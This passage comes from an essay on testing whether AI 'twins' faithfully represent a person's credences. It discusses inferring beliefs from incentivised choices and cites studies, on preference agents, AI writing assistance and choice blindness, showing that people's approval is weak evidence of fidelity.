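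### Predicting what people choose

All of these checks compare the model with people's reports, which may differ from the credences that guide their choices. Those choices provide a partly independent test. The researchers can offer Ana either a ticket that pays $100 if the mill closes or a draw with a 35% chance of paying $100. The prizes are the same, so her attitude to risk shouldn't matter. If she prefers this draw to the ticket, but prefers the ticket to a draw with a 20% chance, her credence is between 20% and 35%. A twin that puts her credence at 45% would wrongly predict that she prefers the ticket both times.

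This method still assumes that $100 is worth as much to her if the mill closes as if it stays open. Asking people for probabilities can also change what they choose afterward, so half of the participants should make their choices before they give any numbers. The researchers should pay out on one randomly selected choice, since people have little reason to think carefully about an imaginary $100.

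The researchers could adapt the method of *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by inferring Ana's credence from half of her choices and checking whether it predicts the rest.

They could then compare how well her reported number, the credence inferred from her other choices, and the twin's estimate each predict her choices. If the twin's estimate predicts them better than her own report does, her behavior could justify preferring the estimate. If nothing predicts her choices, she may not have a stable credence for the twin to match.

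### Is the person's approval good evidence?

Showing Ana her twin's answers and asking whether they are right would be a much easier test, but her approval would not establish that the twin is faithful, because people approve of representations that fit them poorly. Her judgment still matters, since she has a special claim to know what she thinks, and even a good twin would be hard to defend if she rejected it.

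In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), Fell helped 12 people in the UK build AI agents to represent their views on household energy. Each participant corrected a written description of themselves, tested their agent on three scenarios, and revised the description when they disagreed with the agent's answer. Afterward, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well.

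Fell then gave the people and their agents new scenarios separately, and the agreement was mixed. The agents always chose a side, even on questions where some people chose neither. On a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power is short, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favor and the person against. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent. With 12 people, the study can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that people can strongly approve of agents that predict their choices poorly.

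Fell suggests several reasons. The participants had mostly seen their agents succeed, because they fixed failures as they went. They may have become attached to something they had helped make. They may also have shown the Barnum effect, the tendency to believe that a description that would fit almost anyone is specific to oneself. Some changed their own views to match the agent's.

A person's approval may be an especially unreliable test of whether a model has represented their confidence accurately. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, often because they thought it expressed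 their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs came from the AI judged the writers of the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. When people's own writing made them seem unsure, the AI version made them seem about 18 points more confident. In a follow-up study, warning people about such distortions didn't make them edit more or prefer their own paragraphs.

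The readers rated how the writers came across, so we don't know which version was closer to the writers' beliefs. Some people may write more timidly than they feel. Still, if people approve two paragraphs that convey different degrees of confidence, we can't tell from their approval which degree is theirs.

People can even approve the opposite of what they have just said. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick paper survey to reverse two of each participant's answers to moral questions. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the reversed view. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) did something similar during a Swedish election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

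Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the experiment in Argentina. Their paper, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), reports that people were less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. So asking Ana how sure she is that a number is hers should reveal more than asking her to accept or reject it.

Researchers can also test whether Ana's approval is good evidence that her twin is faithful. After the last round, they show her a list of probabilities and warn her that some are wrong. A third are her own earlier answers, a third are those answers moved by 20 percentage points, and a third come from her twin. Her approval of the twin's numbers is useful evidence if she accepts 80% of her own answers and 20% of the moved ones, but it means very little if she accepts 80% and 75%. Researchers could also show her two full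 sets of predictions, one from her own twin and one from the twin of someone similar, and ask which is hers. If she can't tell, she is probably responding to what the two sets have in common.

Her corrections are usually more informative than her approval, because they add facts that the twin didn't have. Fell's participants told their agents about health conditions and caring responsibilities that affected their choices. One man who had opposed automated control of his appliances read his agent's answer and realized that what he minded was control by someone else. The agent may have helped him work out what he thought, and a twin should record the new view. But the researchers should still score the agent against the answer he gave before he read the agent's.
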